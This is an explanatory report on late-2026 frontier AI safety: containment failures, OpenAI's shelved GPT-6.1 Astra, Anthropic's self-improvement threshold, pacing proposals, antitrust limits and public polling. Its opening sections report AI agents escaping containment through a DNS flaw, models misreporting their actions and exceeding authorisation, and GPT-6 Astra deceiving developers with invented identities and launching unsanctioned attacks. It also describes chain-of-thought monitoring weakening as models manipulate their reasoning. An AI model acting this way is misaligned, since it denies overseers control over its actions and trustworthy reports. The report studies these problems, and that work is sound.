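On 20 September, weeks after OpenAI introduced the new controls, a research model in training gained limited internet access by exploiting a flaw in how the company had configured DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can stop a research job from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order. It works through the system that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research team building its own off switch.

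OpenAI paused both times after containment had failed. This is evidence that it will interrupt expensive work after something goes wrong, but weaker evidence that it would stop because test results led it to expect trouble.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI did act on a test result later that month. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex.

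Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra did not always report accurately what it had done and sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without checking back, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. This improvement may be related to the unauthorised actions, because an agent that pushes through obstacles may also push through limits that someone set on purpose. Jain said the right balance was difficult to find.

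OpenAI confirmed the decision in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), which cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The framework's tracked categories cover what a model can do, but this model failed on how it behaved. OpenAI had said in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, and it now requires safety cases and stronger evidence of alignment throughout training.

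*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but objects to a private company making it. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic, and Jackson argues that companies further behind have even stronger reasons to release a risky model. He also doubts that the announcement was a publicity stunt, because investors had been reacting badly to news about model safety.

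The evidence in Jackson's account that is most awkward for OpenAI concerns GPT-6 Astra, which it had already released. On the day of the GPT-6.1 cancellation, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. The standard that stopped GPT-6.1 had therefore allowed the release of a model with serious faults.

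OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November. The company had planned to keep refining the model underlying GPT-6.1 while it investigated the faults, so the cancellation is better understood as a delay of some weeks than as the end of a line of research.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

The capability threshold most relevant to the race is Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, because it is meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in progress.

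For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect. That pace must also be twice the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

Doubling here means two years of progress in one. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms normally each triple in a year, together making training 9 times as effective. Two such years in one would make it 9 × 9, or 81, times as effective. Doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve this, since doubling the work does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

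Anthropic revised the threshold again in July to clarify that progress at a steady overall rate would not count, even if the rate would have been much lower without AI. In that case, AI might only be offsetting a slowdown from other causes, and the company sees no strong reason to expect a runaway trend. The change makes sense for a threshold meant to detect acceleration, but it also means that progress could depend mostly on AI without triggering the rule.

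In May, METR (2026) had already criticised how Anthropic assessed this risk, finding that the research section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how staff used its models. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating all of it.

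That possibility looked much less theoretical after METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood in relation to its policy, according to ETV Bharat.

In an amended share prospectus on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic could therefore still disagree with Cotra about the present, but this makes little difference under the rule, which applies to an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

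Crossing the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop or slow down. The company plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all its critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, and test its models' alignment systematically. It must also publish its progress in a Risk Report with at least one external review.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer at this point should be able to argue convincingly that neither hackers backed by leading states nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to meet that standard or delay only in the two competitive situations described earlier. It is hard to argue that Anthropic has a clear lead when GPT-6.2 Astra nearly ties with Claude Fable 5.2, or that all its competitors have strong safety measures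 given OpenAI's containment failures. Unless Anthropic has private evidence to the contrary, its own policy probably leaves it free to continue.

### How outsiders compare the companies

METR's comparison of policies shows which promises the companies have put in writing, but not how well they keep them. An index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tries to cover conduct as well. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff gathered public information and companies' survey answers on 35 indicators in six areas, and a panel of independent experts then graded eight companies.

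Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which includes plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people. The grades depend on the experts' judgment and on how much each company discloses, so a secretive company may do worse than a more open one with similar practices. They predate Anthropic's rewrite, the restriction on Mythos Preview and both of OpenAI's pauses.

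## What AI developers say about control, and their calls to slow down

OpenAI's chief scientist is nearly as critical of the industry's readiness as the experts who graded it. On 6 September 2026, three days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Six days later, Dario Amodei called for Anthropic and its rivals to slow down. Both men think developers do not control today's systems well enough, but neither explains in much detail how anyone would control a superintelligence. Neither wants to stop building more capable AI.

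### Controlling today's systems

Pachocki begins by saying that developers understand little about the models they train. They can study parts of a model, somewhat as neuroscientists study a brain, but cannot fully describe it. He describes OpenAI's largest training runs as experiments and says the results sometimes surprise the company.

He argues that developers cannot assume a model will apply human principles as a person would, because people do not acquire their values through such training. He distinguishes goal alignment, which means trying to accomplish a user's goal, from value alignment, which means holding to broad principles such as honesty even when instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. He considers value alignment more important in the long run. The difficulty is that a model has to generalise what it learned to situations its training never covered.

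Developers have two main ways to train for alignment, and Pachocki finds a weakness in each:

- They can reward good behaviour while the model learns to complete tasks, usually with another AI checking its actions against written principles. This works well on average but can fail in situations the training missed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, refrained from manipulating people but did other things that were out of scope.
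- They can build on the humanlike ideas a model absorbs from text, for instance by adding carefully chosen examples. Later training on very hard tasks can undo this, because the model may learn to bend its good-sounding thoughts until they justify whatever achieves the goal.

Pachocki suspects that recent incidents involving another company's model were examples of such bending. His description fits Anthropic's account of how Mythos 5 reasoned about its surroundings.

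OpenAI has no good theory of generalisation, so it relies on observing what its models do, and above all on monitoring their chain of thought. It rewards a model for its results and tries not to reward or penalise the written reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct reason to keep bad intentions out of it. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. He hopes that monitors with access to a model's internal activity will help.

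He was more reassuring about Astra, which he called "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute later found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, which is evidence against his claim. Astra may have improved on most ordinary tasks but become worse on a few dangerous ones, which matter more for control.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) relies mainly on the Hugging Face attack as evidence. He argues that a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, if alignment does not improve much, such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His claim that similar, less severe failures have happened across the industry is better supported than this forecast,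 since Anthropic has published its own.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also says people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". This is compatible with Pachocki's essay, because a company can decide whether to train another model and still be unable to predict what an agent will do once it is running.

### Controlling a superintelligence

Based on OpenAI's internal results, Pachocki has a "strong expectation" that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Axios in May that there was a more than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. If that happens, developers have about two years to learn how to control systems that people had little part in making.

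Pachocki concedes that alignment may not improve fast enough to stay ahead of AI systems' intelligence. He wants to use automated research to work on alignment, keep people involved in each round of improvement and build a safety case for each more capable system. This plan requires OpenAI to trust alignment research done by AI before anyone has solved alignment.

Amodei (2026) is more optimistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and hold back their models, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks the right choices can make it "very small", and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain this belief or how Anthropic would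 discover that it was wrong. The objection is strongest for superintelligence. Engineers make aircraft safer by studying and correcting failures, but developers might not get a second attempt with a system that could hide its failures or resist correction.

Some people doubt that companies even intend to keep people in charge. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* discusses the plan of letting AIs take control in the hope that they will use it well. Some AI executives have said this view is common inside Anthropic, though Jan Leike, an alignment researcher there, disavows it. Boaz Barak of OpenAI also wants people to stay in control, by using monitored, aligned AIs to keep ahead of misaligned ones. But he thinks the current path leads quickly to a loss of control. Mowshowitz concludes that the companies have no real plan, and the best alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

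Estimates of the danger vary widely. Shortly before Amodei's September essay, Anthropic researchers warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto says AI safety became a mainstream concern with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and his post on X. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has put the risk above 10%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, says experts are divided between those who see a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation and those who see a chance of 90% or more.

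Nobody can calculate these figures from past cases, because there are none. They reflect how convincing each person finds the arguments, and their wide spread is a reason not to rely on any single number. Soares says that if engineers disagreed in this way about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks such fears are greatly exaggerated. He has long argued that human-level intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world and an ability to plan, which language models lack. He expects different systems to have both eventually, and argues that engineers can build guardrails into them. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence that today's methods can support long, original reasoning, though they do not show that a model understands the physical world. But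 Pachocki writes that an AI becomes dangerous when it surpasses people at enough things, even if it does not match them at everything, and breaking into computers may be one of the most important.

### From a pause mechanism to a slower frontier

Over the summer, Anthropic's leaders moved from asking for the ability to slow down to asking for an actual slowdown. Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June. They wanted a coordinated and verifiable way for developers to slow or temporarily pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage (Arab News, *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development*, 2026). They wrote that a single laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mostly "change who the front-runner is" (*What's Happening Now*). Scientific American's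 *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* found the proposal short on specifics.

A few days later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, which regulators test before they allow them to fly. Independent testers would examine each model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei thought stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he advised against adopting them before the evidence justified them.

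By September he thought testing was not enough, because of the Hugging Face attack and the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors. He said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or act for long on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. In Gan's model, too, delay helps only if safety researchers learn something from it.

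Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Pachocki wanted voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry had shared safety requirements, which he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce.

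Sam Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding capabilities would protect the public from misuse of a new model, but would not prevent an accident inside a laboratory, which is where the Hugging Face attack began. Demis Hassabis also supported Amodei, and had earlier been open to a pause that applied to everyone. Mark Zuckerberg emphasised auditing, saying at the White House in September that companies had agreed to several layers of checks and stressing that the public needed confidence in the technology (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety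 Promises*). President Trump rejected a slowdown.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In it, the signatories say that AI could make the future dramatically better but that nobody can guarantee this. They say the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and they see a real risk that capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argue that society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow the whole frontier deliberately.

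The statement ends with a request for the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories are asking for preparation. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they do not call for a stop or a pause, and they do not call for slower development now either. They do not specify a speed, an event that would trigger a slowdown or a body that would decide, and they ask nothing of their own employers.

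The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved. It had grown to 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. Signatories included Pachocki and research chief Mark Chen from OpenAI, Amodei and several other founders from Anthropic, Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence signed as well. Mowshowitz found SpaceXAI conspicuously missing. He also relayed a rough count for the three companies with the most signatures, which used LinkedIn for the number of employees:

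| Company | Signatories on 28 July | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and other Google staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The statement therefore had strong support among senior researchers, but most employees did not sign it. The count does not show how many non-signers disagreed and how many never considered it.

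Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI was cautious in its endorsement, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if development accelerated enough.

Soares thought the wording was too soft. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from hacking by today's agents to the replacement of humanity, and he doubted that security measures or oversight would hold back a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz agreed that the statement understated the danger, but defended its vagueness because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the risk was or whether it was time to act.

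### What pacing would require

To limit the pace of AI development, someone has to choose a quantity to limit, set the limit and check that every company obeys it. According to Mowshowitz, Barak thinks a cap on the rate of progress is necessary but does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

One candidate is the computing power used for research, which Gan's common rule would limit. An inspector could estimate a company's total computing power from its chip purchases and electricity use. How the company uses that power is harder to establish, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for a paying user. An inspector would therefore need the company's internal records of which jobs ran where. Some work would also slip past narrow limits, as it did past OpenAI's restriction on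 Astra-class work in August.

OpenAI has proposed using perplexity to track whether the industry is speeding up, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower figure means a better prediction. Regulators could plot it over time, but only if companies tested their models on the same text and that text was not in any model's training data. Perplexity at the end of pretraining also leaves out whatever a model gains later from reinforcement learning.

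Amodei prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that a regulator could block the training or use of a model that crossed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Such a threshold would still work if companies learned to train stronger models with fewer chips. Amodei leaves the threshold values to a qualified agency, which would have to solve the problem that troubles Pachocki, the growing difficulty of telling how capable or well aligned a model is.

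Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop their next frontier models. Researchers would keep using the previous model in the meantime, so they would lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. If it would have made them 20% faster, for example, a 90-day wait would lose them about 18 days of work at the old pace. The loss would grow as models improved, so the rule would slow a company most when its research was accelerating fastest.

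Safety work would be exempt from the waiting period, which creates a loophole. Pachocki notes that progress on alignment has usually been closely tied to general progress. Training models on human feedback, for example, is an alignment technique that also made the first AI assistants useful. An inspector would have to decide whether a similar project today counted as safety work.

Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, could check whether a company's training runs matched its promises. An auditor who received only the finished model could not. Mowshowitz writes that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access an employee has, because they also want to protect their trade secrets. Verification between countries would be harder, since China and the United States would each have to admit inspectors or find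 a way to verify compliance without them.

### Why the companies cannot simply agree

Researchers were working on plans for collective pauses well before 2026. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers stop together when tests find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause if the capabilities were dangerous enough. Competitors who want to put such a scheme into a contract face a legal problem as well as a lack of trust.

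The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally treat a plain agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal, without considering whether it had benefits. A joint promise by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to delay better models could look like such an agreement. Executives who make these agreements can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

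A safety motive may not protect the developers from antitrust law. In 1978 a professional society argued before the Supreme Court that it had forbidden engineers to compete on price because cheap work would endanger the public. The court rejected this defence because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial, and only Congress can decide otherwise. The developers' argument is similar, since they also say that competition is making their products dangerous.

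The law does allow some cooperation. Companies can jointly ask the government for rules, as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did. They can share safety research and develop common testing standards, which courts usually judge by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Each company can also decide independently to slow down. Agreeing on a limit to the pace of development carries much more legal risk than agreeing on a test. Exchanging detailed information about unreleased models is also much riskier, although Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that companies need to see each other's progress in order to hold back. An evaluator that reported only whether each company had kept to a limit would probably reduce the risk of sharing information.

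Developers know that coordinating with one another can raise legal problems. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust when he signed the July statement. Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards together while legislators work on binding ones (*Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express). The White House accord of September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These measures are easier to defend in court than a limit on the speed of development.

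Five state legislators who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California urged the companies to go further. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, dated 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the companies would negotiate among themselves and third parties would verify. The legislators expected the technology to move faster than government and thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

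Their support might make a company more willing to talk, but it would not be a defence in court. A state can shield companies from federal competition law only if it clearly adopts a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises what the companies do, and a letter does neither. Congress could solve the problem by permitting pacing agreements or by imposing the limit itself. A legal limit would also bind companies that refused to sign a voluntary agreement.

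### Marketing, self-interest and sincere belief

People have doubted the developers' motives from the start. When Anthropic called for a pause mechanism in June, Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for the sale days before. A week later, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Amodei of using fear as marketing or trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance.

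A warning that AI may soon build itself advertises the company building it. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's June report, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Evidence of marketing does not rule out sincere belief, or the reverse.

The timing is weak evidence of insincerity. Amodei was already asking Congress for regulation in 2023, long before the share sale. He also kept campaigning after the shares began trading in November, when a campaign designed only to sell them could have stopped. Anthropic's founders and employees still benefit from a high share price, though. The anonymous signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", nearly a quarter of the first day's total, gained no personal publicity.

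The charge that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals is better supported. If everyone slows equally, the leaders stay in front, and Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". He also supports limits on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, both of which would hurt Chinese competitors. Willison reports that Anthropic did not join other companies in a letter defending open-weight models, though the company says it has never advocated banning them.

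Other parts of Anthropic's record fit poorly with the charge that it wants protection from competitors. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, all of which apply to Anthropic. He wants federal law to leave states free to go further on safety in most areas, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. A company seeking protection would more naturally ask for one lenient national law and immunity from lawsuits. His proposals would cover only frontier companies, so small newcomers would not have to pay to comply. A waiting period for unusually capable models would delay whichever company was ahead and give the others a chance to catch up.

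#### What Anthropic has given up

Anthropic has unilaterally postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and says no safety incident prompted this. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial".

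At the usual rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, a six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points, roughly a third of the lead that Claude Fable 5.2 briefly held over OpenAI's models. The delay is expensive for a company with Anthropic's computing bills, but investors did not seem alarmed. Early on the day of the announcement, the shares were up about 8% at $98.85, above their offer price of $83, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

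Anthropic's new waiting period delays research much less. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. If the new model would have made researchers 20% faster, they lose less than three days of work by waiting. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait at least four times as long.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, when the only safe course is to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.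 Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei said in September could make a great difference.

Amodei can answer that a company that waited much longer alone would fall behind without slowing the others much, which is why he wants the law to require the longer wait. He admits that self-regulation is not enough, because one careless company could endanger everyone. But he describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could drop even the 14-day wait if a rival pulled ahead.

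## What the public thinks about the speed of AI development

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and many more would welcome a slowdown than oppose one. Support is weaker for a pause and much weaker for a complete stop. Voters also care more about the cost of living than about AI. These opinions matter because a legal limit on AI development, like the one Amodei wants, would have to pass Congress, whose members pay attention to polls.

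The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% said the pace of AI development was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

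Opinion was much the same before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% said "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were unsure. In early May, YouGov (2026) put the "too quickly" share at 71%. Excluding those who were unsure, Pew's share would be 75%, compared with 65% in the AP-NORC poll. Pew and AP-NORC use different methods, so concern may not have fallen, but there is no sign that the summer's break-ins raised it.

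Concern has probably grown since 2023, though the size of the increase depends on the question asked. Humanist Perspectives reported that about 49% of respondents in one academic survey that year thought the pace was too fast. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down and only 8% preferred speeding it up (Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023)). Fox News polling is a better guide to the trend. It found 63% of registered voters extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years.

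### Slow down, pause or stop

Other pollsters have asked what should happen next. Reuters/Ipsos asked 1,277 adults in September 2026 whether a slowdown would be good or bad. CNBC polled 1,000 registered voters from 14 to 18 October, according to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*. Fox News interviewed 1,001 registered voters in December 2025.

Organizations with a cause ran or commissioned two of the polls. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results. In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar (Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*).

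| Pollster | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | A slowdown would be good: 55% | It would be bad: 13% |
| Fox News | Develop AI carefully to manage risks: about 80% | Develop it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
| CNBC | Pause advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules: 52% | Continue, so as not to fall behind China: 32% |
| Future of Life Institute | Never develop superhuman AI: 30%; only once it is confirmed safe and controllable: 34% | Develop it as quickly as possible: 5% |
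| Data for Progress | Support a temporary pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence: 68% | Oppose them: 25% |

Fox's 80% is the highest figure in the table, but voters had only two options. Someone who thought the present pace was about right had to choose between careful and rapid development, and few people oppose being careful. The 2025 Axios Harris poll had a similar design. It found that 77% wanted companies to get AI right the first time even if progress was slower, while 23% preferred rapid advances, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Neither result shows how much delay voters would accept.

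Support fell to a bare majority when CNBC asked about a specific action. But CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, and *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI altogether. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

People who want to slow AI development and stay ahead of China could have both if China slows down too, or if the American lead is long enough to give some of it up. But Americans disagree about working with other countries. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 51% said the United States should coordinate AI regulation internationally and 49% preferred to act independently (Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026)).

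Mentioning China probably makes some people less willing to slow down, but these polls cannot show how many. Fox and CNBC both attached the China argument to the faster option, which 20% of respondents chose in one poll and 32% in the other. The cautious options also differed between the polls. To measure the effect, a pollster would have to leave China out of the question for a randomly chosen half of the sample. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute put the argument to voters in five different ways, and a majority rejected it each time, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*.

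Support for a permanent ban is probably well below two-thirds. Data for Progress found 68% support, but it asked about a pause and a permanent ban together, so a voter who wanted only the pause might well have said yes. The Future of Life Institute offered a separate option to people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe. In that poll, 34% chose this option and 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Together, the two groups make up 64%, close to the Data for Progress figure.

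The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 64% of respondents supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. Respondents could support several approaches at once, and more of them supported regulating AI "like software", which would restrict companies much less than a pause.

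#### The effect of a sponsor

Most people have no settled opinion about superintelligence, so pollsters have to explain it before asking about it, and the explanation can influence the answers. The Future of Life Institute told respondents to its survey that many researchers thought AI could go from expert to superhuman level within "months or even weeks". It also told them that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics feared extreme risks, which is reasonably balanced. Respondents took the benefits seriously, and 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

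The same survey gives weaker evidence that people who know more about AI are more likely to oppose superhuman AI. Among people who scored highly on a quiz about current AI, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the quiz's correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who already thought AI was dangerous could score higher for that reason alone. The pattern reverses when familiarity is measured by employment instead, since 52% of people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development.

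The sponsored polls still have some value despite these problems. CNBC, which used one Democratic and one Republican polling firm, also found more support for a pause than for carrying on. The sponsored polls are least reliable on the most drastic proposals, where exact wording matters most.

### Losing control, jobs and data centres

People who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about very different things. In October 2026 ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans to rate several dangers separately, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* lists the share who saw a high risk of each:

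| Danger | Share who saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People becoming unable to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Hacking ranked first, as one might expect after the summer's incidents. The wording doesn't specify whether a person is directing the AI. This matters because CBS found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but even more worried about people using the models to harm others.

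A third of Americans see a high risk of extinction from AI. In earlier polls, larger shares agreed with broader statements about the threat. In May 2023, 61% agreed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). In late 2025, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed that AI would threaten the future of humanity, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. A person can agree with either statement and still think extinction unlikely, so these results do not show that fear has halved since 2023.

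In June 2026, 53% of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, while 37% did not (Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026)). Fear of unemployment and fear of losing control often go together. In August 2025, 71% worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 67% that it would have consequences people could not control (Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025)). CBS also found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects.

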